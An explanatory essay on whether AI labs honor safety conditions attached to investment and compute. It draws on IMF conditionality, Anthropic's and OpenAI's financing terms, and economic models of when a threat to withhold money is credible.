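# Safety Conditions on AI Investment and Compute Access: Whether Labs Honor Them

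## How a condition on money or compute works

Developing an advanced AI model takes more money and computing capacity than most companies have, so the companies that do it, known as AI labs, depend on outside backers. A backer may be an investor, a lender, a government or a compute provider, which is a company that supplies the computing capacity labs use to train and run their models. Because labs need money and capacity repeatedly, backers can ask for something besides profit in return. A safety condition is a safety or security requirement that a lab must meet to receive or keep money, chips or computing capacity. It might require the lab to let outsiders test a new model before release, or to protect the model's files from theft.

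The practice of attaching conditions to money is much older than AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that have trouble paying for imports and foreign debts, makes its loans depend on what the borrowing government does, and so does the World Bank. Economists call this conditionality. Commercial banks similarly write promises about a company's conduct into its loan contracts. These lenders have used conditions for decades, and most of the vocabulary for safety conditions comes from them.

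### What each backer can withhold

An investor can hold back the next tranche, or instalment, of its money. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion more to the lab Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that $10 billion was immediate and that the other $30 billion depends on milestones, the stated results or events that release a tranche. Milestones can concern business alone. The contracts that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing let Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

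A lender can refuse further credit or charge more for it, and a compute provider can refuse capacity. When Anthropic announced a funding round, it listed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for chips at its Colossus sites. A government can deny a license to export chips or exclude a lab from a subsidized computing program. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists export controls and subsidized access among the ways governments already use computing power to steer AI.

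Sastry and colleagues also explain why computing power suits this purpose better than data, algorithms or trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to restrict. A supplier can physically keep a chip from a user. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and the amount of computation is easy to measure. A few companies dominate key steps in making the chips. A provider that stops supply can therefore hold up a lab's next model, but the lab keeps the files of its last one and may be able to run them elsewhere.

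The same few companies often fill several roles. Rijo notes that firms that sell Anthropic its computing power also lend it money and buy its shares. Such a backer can withhold computing power, loans or investment, but it also has more to lose by doing so, because a lab without chips is a poor customer and a poor investment.

### From negotiation to payment

One condition of Sri Lanka's current IMF loan forbids new external arrears, which means the government may not fall behind on its payments to foreign creditors.

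The parties first negotiate the terms. According to the IMF's description of its conditionality, a borrowing government sets out its program in a letter of intent, typically with a memorandum that gives the details. The IMF's Executive Board then approves the loan, which is equivalent to signing a contract. The Board approved a 48-month loan of about $3 billion for Sri Lanka on March 20, 2023. Approval allows the first payment, and later payments depend on reports and reviews.

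Sri Lanka met the arrears condition at six test dates in a row, from June 2023 to September 2025, according to the IMF's *Sri Lanka Fifth and Sixth Reviews Under the Extended Arrangement* (2026). It breached the condition in November 2025 because a cybercrime incident had caused the government to miss $2.5 million of debt payments to Australia (0.002 percent of Sri Lanka's GDP). IMF staff finished their report in May 2026, soon after the incident was discovered.

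The staff and the government had already agreed on the review on April 9, but no money could be released until the government completed several further steps and the Board approved, according to Farzan's *IMF Board Decision on Sri Lanka Within Weeks* (2026). The government also asked for a waiver, which is a backer's decision to pay even though the recipient has not met a condition. It argued that the breach was minor and that it was fixing the cause, with new payment procedures by the end of June and a new debt-management system by the end of August. Staff recommended the waiver. On May 27 the Board completed the review, and the IMF (2026) announced that Sri Lanka could draw about $695 million at once, even though the country had also breached a condition against new import restrictions. In December the Board waived three conditions, including the one on arrears, and released about $340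 million more, according to IANS's *IMF board unlocks $340 million for Sri Lanka after seventh review* (2026).

The program also stops if the two sides cannot agree during a review on how to repair a breach. The staff paper *Conditionality in Fund-Supported Programs* (IMF, 2001) reports that such interruptions occurred in a minority of cases.

An AI deal could run through the same stages. Suppose a compute provider agrees to supply a lab for three years if independent testers examine each new model before release. The two sides negotiate what counts as a new model and who counts as independent. They sign, and the provider makes the first block of capacity available. The lab sends in the testers' reports, and every six months the provider reviews them and decides whether to continue, continue with a waiver, or stop.

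These arrangements protect the recipient too. IMF staff write that a condition gives the IMF the right to stop paying and also assures the country that the money will keep coming if it does what it agreed to do. For the lender, they compare it to a "stop-loss" option, which helps it avoid putting more money into a failing loan. *Conditionality and design of IMF-supported programmes*, a European Central Bank paper by the IRC Task Force on IMF and Global Financial Governance Issues (2019), adds that accepting conditions works as a kind of collateral, because the IMF charges risky and safe borrowers the same rates. Conditions also limit moral hazard, the temptation to be careless when rescue is easy to get.

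Most of these reasons come from a lender's concern for its own money. They apply only partly to AI, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the deal, and a backer that overlooks a breach of a safety condition may lose nothing.

### Prior actions, criteria, benchmarks and covenants

The IMF uses several kinds of condition, which differ in when the borrower must act and what happens if it doesn't. A prior action is a step the borrower must take before the IMF pays. Sri Lanka had committed to setting electricity prices that cover costs, but its tariffs fell short from January 2026, and an average increase of 10.9 percent approved on March 31 did not fully reflect higher fuel costs. The IMF therefore made a further tariff revision a prior action for the May review, and Sri Lanka complied. A prior action requires little trust, since the IMF sees the step before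 it pays. But it reveals less about the borrower's intentions because, as IMF staff observed in 2001, a government's commitment to reform is hard to tell apart from its wish for the loan.

A performance criterion is a condition that the recipient must meet, or have formally waived, before receiving the next tranche. Examples include the ban on new arrears and a minimum level of foreign reserves, which Sri Lanka missed at the end of June 2026. The IMF sets quantitative criteria only for specific, measurable things under the government's control. These criteria favor the borrower, because a country that meets them and the other terms can count on the money, while missing one leads to a discussion of the reasons.

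Structural benchmarks are looser. They cover reforms that often can't be measured by a number, and the IMF weighs them in the overall review without requiring a waiver for a miss. Of the 22 due in Sri Lanka by the end of February 2026, the government met 16, some of them late. One of the six it missed was an amendment to customs law, but it achieved the amendment's purpose through a memorandum between the customs service and the country's investment board. This flexibility makes the standard vague, and in 2001 the IMF's own staff could not say how many missed benchmarks should hold up a review. One way to harden a soft condition is to follow it with a prior action, as the IMF did after the government missed the benchmark on electricity pricing.

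Private loan and investment contracts rely on covenants, which are promises whose breach gives the other side stated rights. A typical covenant caps a company's debts and lets the bank demand early repayment if the company exceeds the cap. Anthropic's contract with Broadcom has a milder remedy. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of debt notes in place of cash rent for chips. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a contractual "Breach Period". On $1 billion of notes, the difference is about $40 million a year before compounding. Broadcom would earn more by charging the higher rate, but would lose a customer if it cut off the chips.

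Invented AI versions of the four might look like this:

| Instrument | Possible AI version | If the lab misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action | An outside firm audits the security of the lab's model files before the first chips arrive | The provider ships nothing |
| Performance criterion | The lab runs an agreed set of tests for dangerous abilities before each release | The backer stops the next tranche or grants a waiver |
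| Structural benchmark | The lab sets up a safety office that reports to its board by a given date | The backer weighs the delay at the next review |
| Covenant | The lab promises to report serious security incidents within ten days | The backer may raise the interest rate, send inspectors or suspend supply |

Performance criteria for safety are hard to write. The IMF can count the dollars in a reserve account, but a backer has to judge whether a lab's safety tests were rigorous enough. If the criterion only requires the lab to run tests, the lab could satisfy it with a weak one. IMF staff saw the same problem in economics, where a country may hit its target while the policy behind it is off track.

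### Conditions, laws and pledges

A safety condition on money or compute reaches only the labs that want the backer's money or compute. A lab that funds itself, or finds a less demanding backer before it signs, can lawfully avoid the condition. By contrast, a law that requires safety testing binds every lab within its scope, including those that need no outside money, and the state can back it with fines.

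The IMF's 1979 guidelines, which the IMF staff paper reproduces, stated that its stand-by arrangements, a standard form of loan, "are not international agreements", and ruled out contractual language in them. A government that misses a performance criterion loses its assurance of the next payment, but it breaks no treaty. A covenant has more legal force, because a court can enforce a contract, but it binds only the parties who signed.

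An export control is a law, so chip sellers must obey it whether or not they take government money. A license under that law can also set conditions that the buyer must meet to get the chips.

A voluntary pledge is backed by neither a condition nor a law. If a lab announces that it will test its models and then does not, critics can complain and customers may leave, but no payment or shipment depends on the promise. A pledge, a condition and a law may all use the same wording. A lab's published testing policy is a pledge, but an investor can make it a condition by tying the next tranche of funding to it, and a legislature can make it law.

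### When a lab complies

A simple comparison of costs predicts whether a lab will honor a condition. The lab complies when

c − b ≤ d × w × L

where

- c is the cost of complying;
- b is the lab's own benefit from the measure, or its ownership, meaning the degree to which it wants the measure for its own reasons;
- d is the chance that the backer sees a breach;
- w is the chance that the backer, having seen it, withholds;
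- L is the loss to the lab from the withholding, after it has found what substitutes it can.

A lab that complies pays c and gains b, so the left side of the formula is the net cost of complying. A lab that breaches avoids this net cost but has a d × w chance of losing L, so the right side is the expected penalty for breaching.

In an invented example, testing costs the lab $200 million, and the backer has an even chance of noticing a breach (d = 0.5). The backer would act on one in five of the breaches it notices (w = 0.2), and the lab would lose $1 billion if it did. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $100 million. A lab that sees no value in testing (b = 0) breaches, because testing costs more than the expected penalty. If testing is worth $150 million to the lab, perhaps because customers ask for the results, the net cost falls to $50 million and the lab complies.

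The backer could get the first lab to comply without changing the lab's mind about testing. Perfect monitoring (d = 1) would double the expected penalty to $200 million, which is just enough. Acting on two in five detected breaches would have the same effect. But because the terms multiply, a low value for one limits the effect of raising the others. If the lab could replace most of what it lost, so that L fell to $250 million, the penalty would shrink to $25 million, and even certain detection would raise it only to $50 million.

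Economists have long applied related reasoning to the IMF. In their principal-agent models, a lender (the principal) tries to buy reforms that a government (the agent) does not want and that the lender cannot fully observe. IMF staff summarized the results in 2001 by saying that such conditions are unlikely to bring about reform unless the government shares the reform's broad aims. In the formula's terms, the expected penalty tends to be too small by itself, and b has to make up the difference. The staff disliked describing the IMF as buying reforms and preferred to call the loan and the reform two parts of one agreed package. The formula also covers that case, since a recipient with a high b needs little threat of a penalty to comply.

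This calculation leaves out reputation, repeated dealing and risk aversion. L counts only what this backer withholds, but other backers may see a breach and judge the lab by it. The IRC Task Force cites the presumed power of IMF approval to attract other lenders as a further reason for conditions, and a borrower that lost the approval could lose those lenders' money too. When the two sides deal repeatedly, a lab may comply at a loss this year to get better terms next year. A backer that overlooks one breach may also lead the lab to expect the same again, which lowers the lab's estimate of w. Finally, a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 billion averages out at $100 million, but a lab that could not survive the loss would pay much more than that to avoid it.

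The formula also assumes that every breach is a choice by a lab that knows exactly what the condition means. But Sri Lanka missed its payments to Australia because of a crime. According to IMF staff, a country may exceed a ceiling on its central bank's domestic assets because its monetary policy is too loose or because the original forecast of the public's demand for money was wrong. A lab and a compute provider could disagree in good faith about whether an update to an existing model is a "new model" that needs testing. A larger penalty would not settle that dispute, though a clearer definition in the contract might have prevented it.

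## What investors in AI labs make conditional

Contracts between AI labs and their investors are usually private, but Anthropic had to publish some of its own when it prepared to list on the stock market. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, came with 33 exhibits, including, by Rijo's count, five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. The agreements cover tens of billions of dollars that Anthropic can obtain only on stated terms, so they show in unusual detail what large backers ask of a lab.

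### Revenue targets and chip deliveries

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and agreed to provide more money later. Rijo puts the funding that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion. Zinner (2026) writes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that up to $20 billion is still available, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Anthropic gets this money only if its revenue over the preceding twelve months reaches set targets and certain conditions in its compute agreements with third parties hold. If revenue falls short, Google may defer the payment. Anthropic reports that it has exceeded the targets in the past, and by June 30 it had drawn none of the money.

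The revenue targets could affect safety, even though they aren't about it. If Anthropic held back a model for two more months of testing, it would lose two months of sales from that model, and Google could also defer funding if the delay took revenue below a target. How much this matters depends on how close Anthropic is to the targets, which it blacked out in the published contract. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and has beaten its targets so far, so it probably has room for a delay.

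Google also held an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Zinner notes that using the option would reduce the remaining facility by up to the same amount. Part of Google's support could therefore not be subject to the revenue condition.

Amazon has invested in Anthropic in stages since 2023. EconoTimes reports $8 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and two purchases of preferred shares for $5 billion each in the second quarter of 2026. Another $15 billion is available. Zinner reports that Anthropic can draw this money $5 billion at a time as it meets milestones for computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, instead describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing power. If Cape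 Fear is right, the money depends on Amazon's own deliveries, and Anthropic has little to comply with.

Under both descriptions, Amazon's investment is tied to computing capacity. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, so Amazon is partly financing its own customer. It makes sense for Amazon to pay out as the capacity comes into service. A safety-testing milestone would not link payments to capacity, and it could slow Anthropic's spending.

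### Broadcom's penalties

Broadcom's agreement has the harshest penalties of the three. Broadcom accepts notes in place of rent, and each quarter's interest on them is added to the debt. The full $42 billion of notes equals about a quarter of the $161.2 billion in Broadcom equipment leases reported in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), which takes the figure from the registration statement.

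Broadcom has other protections besides the higher interest rate during a Breach Period. In April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more, Reuters reported in *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, published by KSL. Certain payment or performance defaults could also make a large part of the lease due immediately, and would limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it.

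A lab will evidently sign a contract with a deposit, a penalty rate and a demand for early payment if it needs the chips enough. Broadcom uses these remedies to protect its rent. A backer could attach the same remedies to the theft of a model's files or to a skipped safety test. Broadcom can tell from its bank account when a rent payment is missed, but the backer would need some other way to establish a breach.

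### Shares without votes

An investor can also influence a company by voting on who runs it, but Anthropic gave its largest partners little opportunity to do this. Its ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, while its Class N shares carry the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic states in the registration that Class N holders are "primarily strategic business partners".

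EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that the two investors are expected to hold about 28 percent of the company between them after the listing. The financing agreements cap Amazon at 12 percent and Google at 14.99 percent, but each investor can waive its own cap. A company owned by Anthropic's founders controls ordinary shareholder votes, and a separate trust chooses most of the board.

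If Amazon or Google came to think that Anthropic was careless about safety, it could not use its Class N shares to vote against the directors responsible. It could sell the shares, but Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides that they generally become voting shares on a sale to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer would get the vote. While Amazon or Google holds the shares, any formal influence it has over safety has to come from a contract.

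### The missing safety covenant

The published accounts of these contracts report no safety covenant, such as a term that makes money or chips conditional on a test for dangerous abilities, a security standard for model files, or an outside inspection. These accounts, from Rijo, Zinner, KSL, EconoTimes and Cape Fear Advisors, describe revenue targets, capacity milestones, ownership caps, interest rates and defaults on leases.

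Safety appears on the opening pages of the registration statement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Its stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors have this duty regardless of who invests, and it does not give Google or Amazon the right to withhold an installment of their investment.

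The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's registration closely for what it implied about safety, but none of the ten main takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is about a condition set by an investor. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, Anthropic expected buyers of its shares to worry more about lost profit than about lax testing.

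Still, a safety term could exist without appearing in any of these accounts. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including chip prices, Google's revenue targets and the capacity units behind Amazon's milestones. Parties can also put special rights in a side letter, a separate agreement between a company and one investor, which may never become public. Public records can even make it hard to tell whether a relationship exists. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings for the year and found eighteen relationships, only four of which were named in both sides' documents. Google's parent company, Alphabet, refers to its counterparty as "a private company".

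A safety condition that could stop $15 billion from Amazon would be hard to hide in these agreements, but a right to hear about test results or a promise to report a security incident could more easily be left out. Under the rule that Anthropic cited for its redactions, a company may leave out information only if it is private or confidential and also not material, meaning roughly that it would not matter to a reasonable investor. A safety breach that could stop that investment would matter a great deal to anyone buying the shares. The redactions that Rijo lists also mostly remove numbers and leave the general purpose of a provision visible, so a reader can learn that Google set revenue targets but not what they are.

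The exhibits also concern just one lab, Anthropic. OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft included a joint board to review the safety of model releases, so at least one large backer has had a formal role in safety review. The Anthropic evidence supports only the conclusion that the lab's biggest known financing conditions are commercial, and that any safety terms alongside them are probably small or have little money attached.

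### SoftBank's deadline for OpenAI

A 2025 case shows more clearly whether a lab honors a large condition, although that condition was unrelated to safety testing. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. From 2019, it raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' returns and answered to the nonprofit's board, but investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, announced on April 1, 2025 that it would lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. It planned to provide $30 billion itself and find other investors for the rest. The first $10 billion was due that month, and the remaining $30 billion was due in December. If OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year, the second payment could fall by $20 billion, to $10 billion.

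OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, about two months before the deadline, after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. In December SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its own share of the investment.

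Under the formula for when a lab complies, almost everything favored compliance. SoftBank would almost certainly notice whether OpenAI had changed its legal form, so the chance of detection (d) was close to one. The loss (L) was $20 billion, unless OpenAI could raise that sum elsewhere. SoftBank also had a reason to carry out the threat, because capped shares were worth less to it.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to want the change. In December 2024, months before SoftBank's deal, it had announced a plan to restructure, and it expected to need far more money than capped shares could attract. Investors in its $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could reportedly also reclaim their money if the company did not convert within two years. OpenAI might well have restructured without SoftBank's deadline. The deadline probably affected the timing more than the decision, since talks with two attorneys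 general and with Microsoft could easily have run into 2026.

Under OpenAI's first restructuring plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in the final structure the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors. SoftBank still paid. It got the uncapped shares it wanted and evidently accepted either arrangement for governing the company. Many of OpenAI's critics cared most about the nonprofit's control, because they saw it as a safeguard against putting profit before safety.

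A backer that wanted a safety condition to work as well as SoftBank's condition on OpenAI could also set a deadline, a visible event and a known penalty. For example, the condition could read, "Complete an outside security audit by December 31, or the next payment falls by two thirds." It would be harder to make a lab as eager to comply as OpenAI was.

### Investors who wanted a say over safety

A few backers did try to influence how labs handled safety. In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was still purely a nonprofit. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could decide how to spend it. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with the lab rather than from the money. As part of that partnership, Holden Karnofsky, who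 led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

The board seat gave Karnofsky a vote and let him see the lab's plans, but Open Philanthropy's financial influence soon shrank. In 2019 OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft, more than thirty times the grant. Once the three-year grant ended, Open Philanthropy had no more instalments to withhold. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

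Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and Toner then left the board. A board seat can last longer than the funding that secured it, but it gives a funder influence only to the extent that the board itself has power. The board met in private, so it is difficult to judge how far Karnofsky changed particular safety decisions.

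Anthropic's first investors had a similar motive. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who pays for research on the dangers of AI, led the company's $124 million funding round in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also took part. They received shares, and no safety condition from that round is widely known.

Tallinn says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders can raise money easily, so without him Anthropic would have relied on venture capital from the start. His giving also grows with his wealth, and he thinks it is needed most if AI advances quickly. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking program he largely finances, rose from about $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, which limited how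 much he could give, but Anthropic's listing should make selling easier.

Tallinn accepts that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI should invest in it. One critic replied that early backing from people known for worrying about safety may have made Anthropic easier to launch, and that investors could at least publish their concerns before investing. Tallinn thought such backing might have helped with recruiting, but was unsure. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signaling approval of its plans and partly for fear of becoming biased in its favor.

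Tallinn's main argument also explains why he would have had little power to impose a condition. If Anthropic could have raised the same money from venture capitalists, it could have refused any demand he made and gone to them. By his account, though, the founders didn't want the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in their early strategy, which gave them a reason to prefer him. They might have accepted a modest safety condition to keep him as an investor, but they were unlikely to accept a demanding one.

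A lab can also lose a safety-minded investor when that investor's stake is sold. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried gave heavily to work on AI risk, put $500 million into Anthropic for non-voting shares. FTX went bankrupt that November. In 2024 its administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion, and a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala was the largest buyer in the first sale. The administrators had to repay FTX's creditors, so they had a strong reason to sell to the highest bidder.

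In November 2023, more than 35 venture capital firms signed voluntary commitments drawn up by Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit co-founded by Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst. The commitments asked start-ups to forecast their products' risks, test the products for safety and be open about how they work. The investors agreed to make reasonable efforts to encourage these practices in the companies they funded, and to consider them when evaluating possible investments.

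The investors' pledge did not oblige them to withhold money from anyone. A firm could encourage a start-up to test its products and still invest if the start-up declined. General Catalyst is now one of Anthropic's backers, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). There is no well-known case of a signatory refusing or withdrawing money because a lab ignored the commitments. Some firms may have raised safety in private meetings, and founders may have listened, but the pledge created no public record that would show this.

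### Why the terms favor founders

When many investors want shares in the same few companies, the companies can choose the investors who ask for the least. *When Everyone Wants In*, an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, describes how this has changed AI deals. Private funds worldwide held $4.63 trillion of uninvested money in mid-2025, and many had limited time to spend it. An investor that negotiated for too long could miss the funding round.

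Founders have used this position to limit investors' control. Goodwin describes boards on which founders have the final say, founder shares with ten votes each, and founders' vetoes over mergers or later funding rounds. Investors' vetoes have narrowed. In a standard deal, an investor may be able to block a sale of the company, but in some AI deals it can do so only if the sale would return less than an agreed multiple of its money. A veto over releasing an untested model would belong in the same part of the contract, and an investor that cannot keep its usual veto over a sale is in a weak position to ask for a new one.

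Some first deals also combine two funding rounds and fix the price of the second in advance. This reduces uncertainty for the founder, but investors lose a chance to review the company's conduct and set new terms.

Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was an extreme example in 2025. The company was seven months old and raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) relays a report that Murati would have one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined. The founding team's shares would reportedly carry 100 times the votes of standard shares. Don Butler, a venture investor, told Garfinkle that someone might accept these terms because a large company would probably buy the team for at least the amount invested, making the money fairly safe, and because success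 could make the lab the next Google. An investor who reasons this way sees little to gain from any covenant.

Some labs have also set terms for their investors, but without enforcement these are apparently as weak as investors' requests to labs. The Information reported that OpenAI asked investors in its $6.6 billion round to stop backing rivals, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The request was not binding and carried no penalty. One investor who had invested a large sum said that OpenAI's objection alone would not prevent an investment in a competitor.

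The new terms have so far appeared only in a narrow group of highly sought-after companies, according to Goodwin, and standard investor protections are still normal elsewhere. Nnamdi Okike, another investor quoted by Garfinkle, expected arrangements like Murati's to stay rare because they defeat the purpose of having a board. But the companies getting these terms include the labs building the most advanced models, where safety conditions would be most needed.

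Giving investors little control is not necessarily bad for safety. Most investors want a return, and an investor with a strong veto could use it to hurry a release as well as to delay one. Founders who care more about safety than their backers do may protect it by keeping control, which was part of why Tallinn's money appealed to Anthropic. This arrangement depends on the founders' judgment, and an investor who comes to doubt that judgment has few formal ways to act.

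However, Garfinkle notes that if a company's performance is mediocre, its next investors will ask for more traditional rights. Investors could most easily obtain a safety condition then, from a lab that has fallen behind and urgently needs money. The leading labs, whose models are probably the most dangerous, would be least likely to accept one.

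## When the threat to withhold is believed

A lab that accepts a safety condition may still doubt that its backer would enforce it. Stopping a payment or switching off chips hurts the lab but usually hurts the backer too, and the backer has to decide after the breach has happened. The formula for when a lab complies treats w, the chance that the backer withholds after seeing a breach, as fixed. In practice, w depends on what the backer would gain and lose by withholding.

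### A game in two steps

Suppose a lab moves first and either runs the safety tests in its contract or skips them. The backer sees what the lab did, and then either keeps supplying it or withholds. The backer withholds only if

H + R > V + S + D

where

- H is the harm the backer avoids by withholding, as far as it cares about that harm;
- R is what a reputation for firmness is worth to it;
- V is the revenue it loses, after it has sold to someone else what it can;
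- S is the fall in the value of any shares it owns in the lab;
- D is the extra loss on earlier loans if the lab can no longer repay them.

In the invented example from before, the tests would cost the lab $200 million and a cut-off would cost it $1 billion. Assume also that the lab's backer values the avoided harm at $50 million and its own reputation at $100 million. By cutting the lab off, the backer would lose $400 million of revenue and $150 million on its shares. It has made no loans. The table measures each outcome against the one in which the lab skips the tests and the backer does nothing.

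| Outcome | Lab | Backer |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests, backer supplies | −$200 million | +$50 million |
| Lab skips tests, backer supplies | $0 | $0 |
| Lab skips tests, backer withholds | −$1 billion | −$400 million |

Solving such a game means starting from the end. Once the lab has skipped the tests, the backer would lose $400 million by withholding and nothing by continuing, so it continues. The lab can predict this, so it skips the tests. The threatened penalty has no effect, even though it is five times the cost of testing. Raising it to $10 billion would not help, because the lab doesn't expect to pay it.

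The backer would do better if it could commit to the cut-off in advance. If the lab knew that failing to test would automatically trigger a cut-off, it would test, and the backer would gain $50 million without cutting anyone off. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan to announce beforehand is not the best one to carry out afterwards.

Reputation can solve the problem for a backer that deals with many labs. If it supplies ten labs and overlooks a breach by one, the other nine learn that it may overlook theirs, so R may be large enough to justify an expensive cut-off. A backer with a single big customer gains much less from punishing a breach as a warning to others. R can also be negative, because customers may avoid a supplier known for cutting labs off. A lab rarely knows exactly how its backer weighs these effects, so w is normally a guess between zero and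 one.

### Why aid donors keep paying

In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described a related problem, the Samaritan's dilemma. Reliably helping people in need gives them less reason to avoid needing help. Jakob Svensson applied the idea to foreign aid in *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?* (2000). In his model, a donor cares about the poor in several countries. Each government first decides how much effort to put into reform, which is a burden on the government but makes a good economic result more likely. The donor divides its aid after seeing the results. At that stage it does the most good by giving more to the countries that did worse, and governments that expect this put in less effort.

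As a made-up example of how strong the effect can be, suppose reform causes a government 10 units of political trouble and raises the chance of a good year from 40 to 70 percent. Without aid, a good year is worth 50 units more to the government than a bad one, so reform brings an expected gain of 0.3 × 50, or 15 units, which outweighs the trouble. If the donor gives 30 units in bad years, the difference between good and bad years falls to 20 units and the expected gain to 6, so the government doesn't reform. Giving the 30 units in good years instead would raise the gain to 24, but the donor would then have to send nothing in bad years, even as people suffered.

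One of Svensson's remedies is for the donor to hand part of its budget to an agency that cares less about poverty than the donor does. Such an agency would find it easier to withhold the money, and recipient governments would know that.

Svensson's later paper, *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It* (2003), looks at how donors organize their budgets. Donors usually commit money to a particular country in advance. If that country misses its conditions, the officials in charge have no other use for the money, so they pay. He examined World Bank adjustment loans, which governments received in return for economic reforms, and found no link between how far a government had reformed and how much of its loan the Bank paid out.

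He proposed that donors commit one sum to a group of countries and divide it according to performance. Paying a government that broke its promises would then leave less money for those that kept theirs, so the donor would find it much easier to refuse. Comparing countries also helps the donor tell bad luck from low effort, since a fall in coffee prices hits all coffee exporters at once.

In one respect, withholding is easier for a compute provider than for Svensson's donor, because cutting off a careless lab may prevent harm, whereas withholding aid hurts the people the donor wants to help. Withholding is hard for the provider mostly for commercial reasons.

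### Kenya's repeated sale

Paul Collier, a development economist at Oxford, gave the best-known example of an empty threat in *The Failure of Conditionality* (1997). He wrote that over fifteen years Kenya's government agreed to the same agricultural reform four times in exchange for World Bank aid, and reversed it each time after the aid had arrived.

Repeated dealing gave the Bank many chances to build a reputation for firmness, but after each reversal it faced much the same choice, with a poor country that needed money and a lending program that it wanted to continue. The government also learned from each new loan that a reversal had few consequences. Taking the money and then reversing the measure works only if the measure is easy to undo. A lab could hire a safety team before a tranche is due and dissolve it afterwards, but it could not take back an inspection report that outsiders had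 already published.

Earlier loans make a lender even less willing to withhold money. If a borrower owes $1 billion and will default unless it gets another $100 million, the lender may provide the money even if the borrower hasn't met its conditions. *Policy Selectivity Forgone* (2003), by Nancy Birdsall, Stijn Claessens and Ishac Diwan, tests for this pattern in 37 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1978 to 1998. Where countries owed a lot to multilateral lenders such as the World Bank, the quality of their policies made no difference to the net amount donors provided. Broadcom could end up in a similar position with Anthropic. If it holds tens of billions of dollars of the lab's notes, cutting off the lab's chips would endanger Broadcom's own repayment.

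Donors have occasionally carried out the threat. In November 1991 Kenya's main donors met in Paris and together held back new aid for six months, asking for political as well as economic reform. Because they acted together, Kenya could not play one donor off against another. Within weeks, in December, the ruling party agreed to end the one-party state. Kenyans had been campaigning for that themselves, so donor pressure was not the only cause.

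### The "harm humanity" statement

Something close to a safety condition on compute appeared in May 2026. Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. In February, SpaceX had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post Musk then wrote, saying that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic the week before, was impressed by how they tried to make Claude good for humanity, and was content to lease them the site. SpaceX reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

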